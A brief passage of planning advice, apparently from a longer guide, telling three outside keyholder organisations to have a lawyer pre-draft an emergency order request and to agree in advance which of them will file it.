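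Before anything goes wrong, the outside keyholders should have a lawyer draft the request for an emergency order, with blanks for the date and facts. They should also agree which of them will file it, because if each of the three organisations expects another to do so, the first night could pass without a request.
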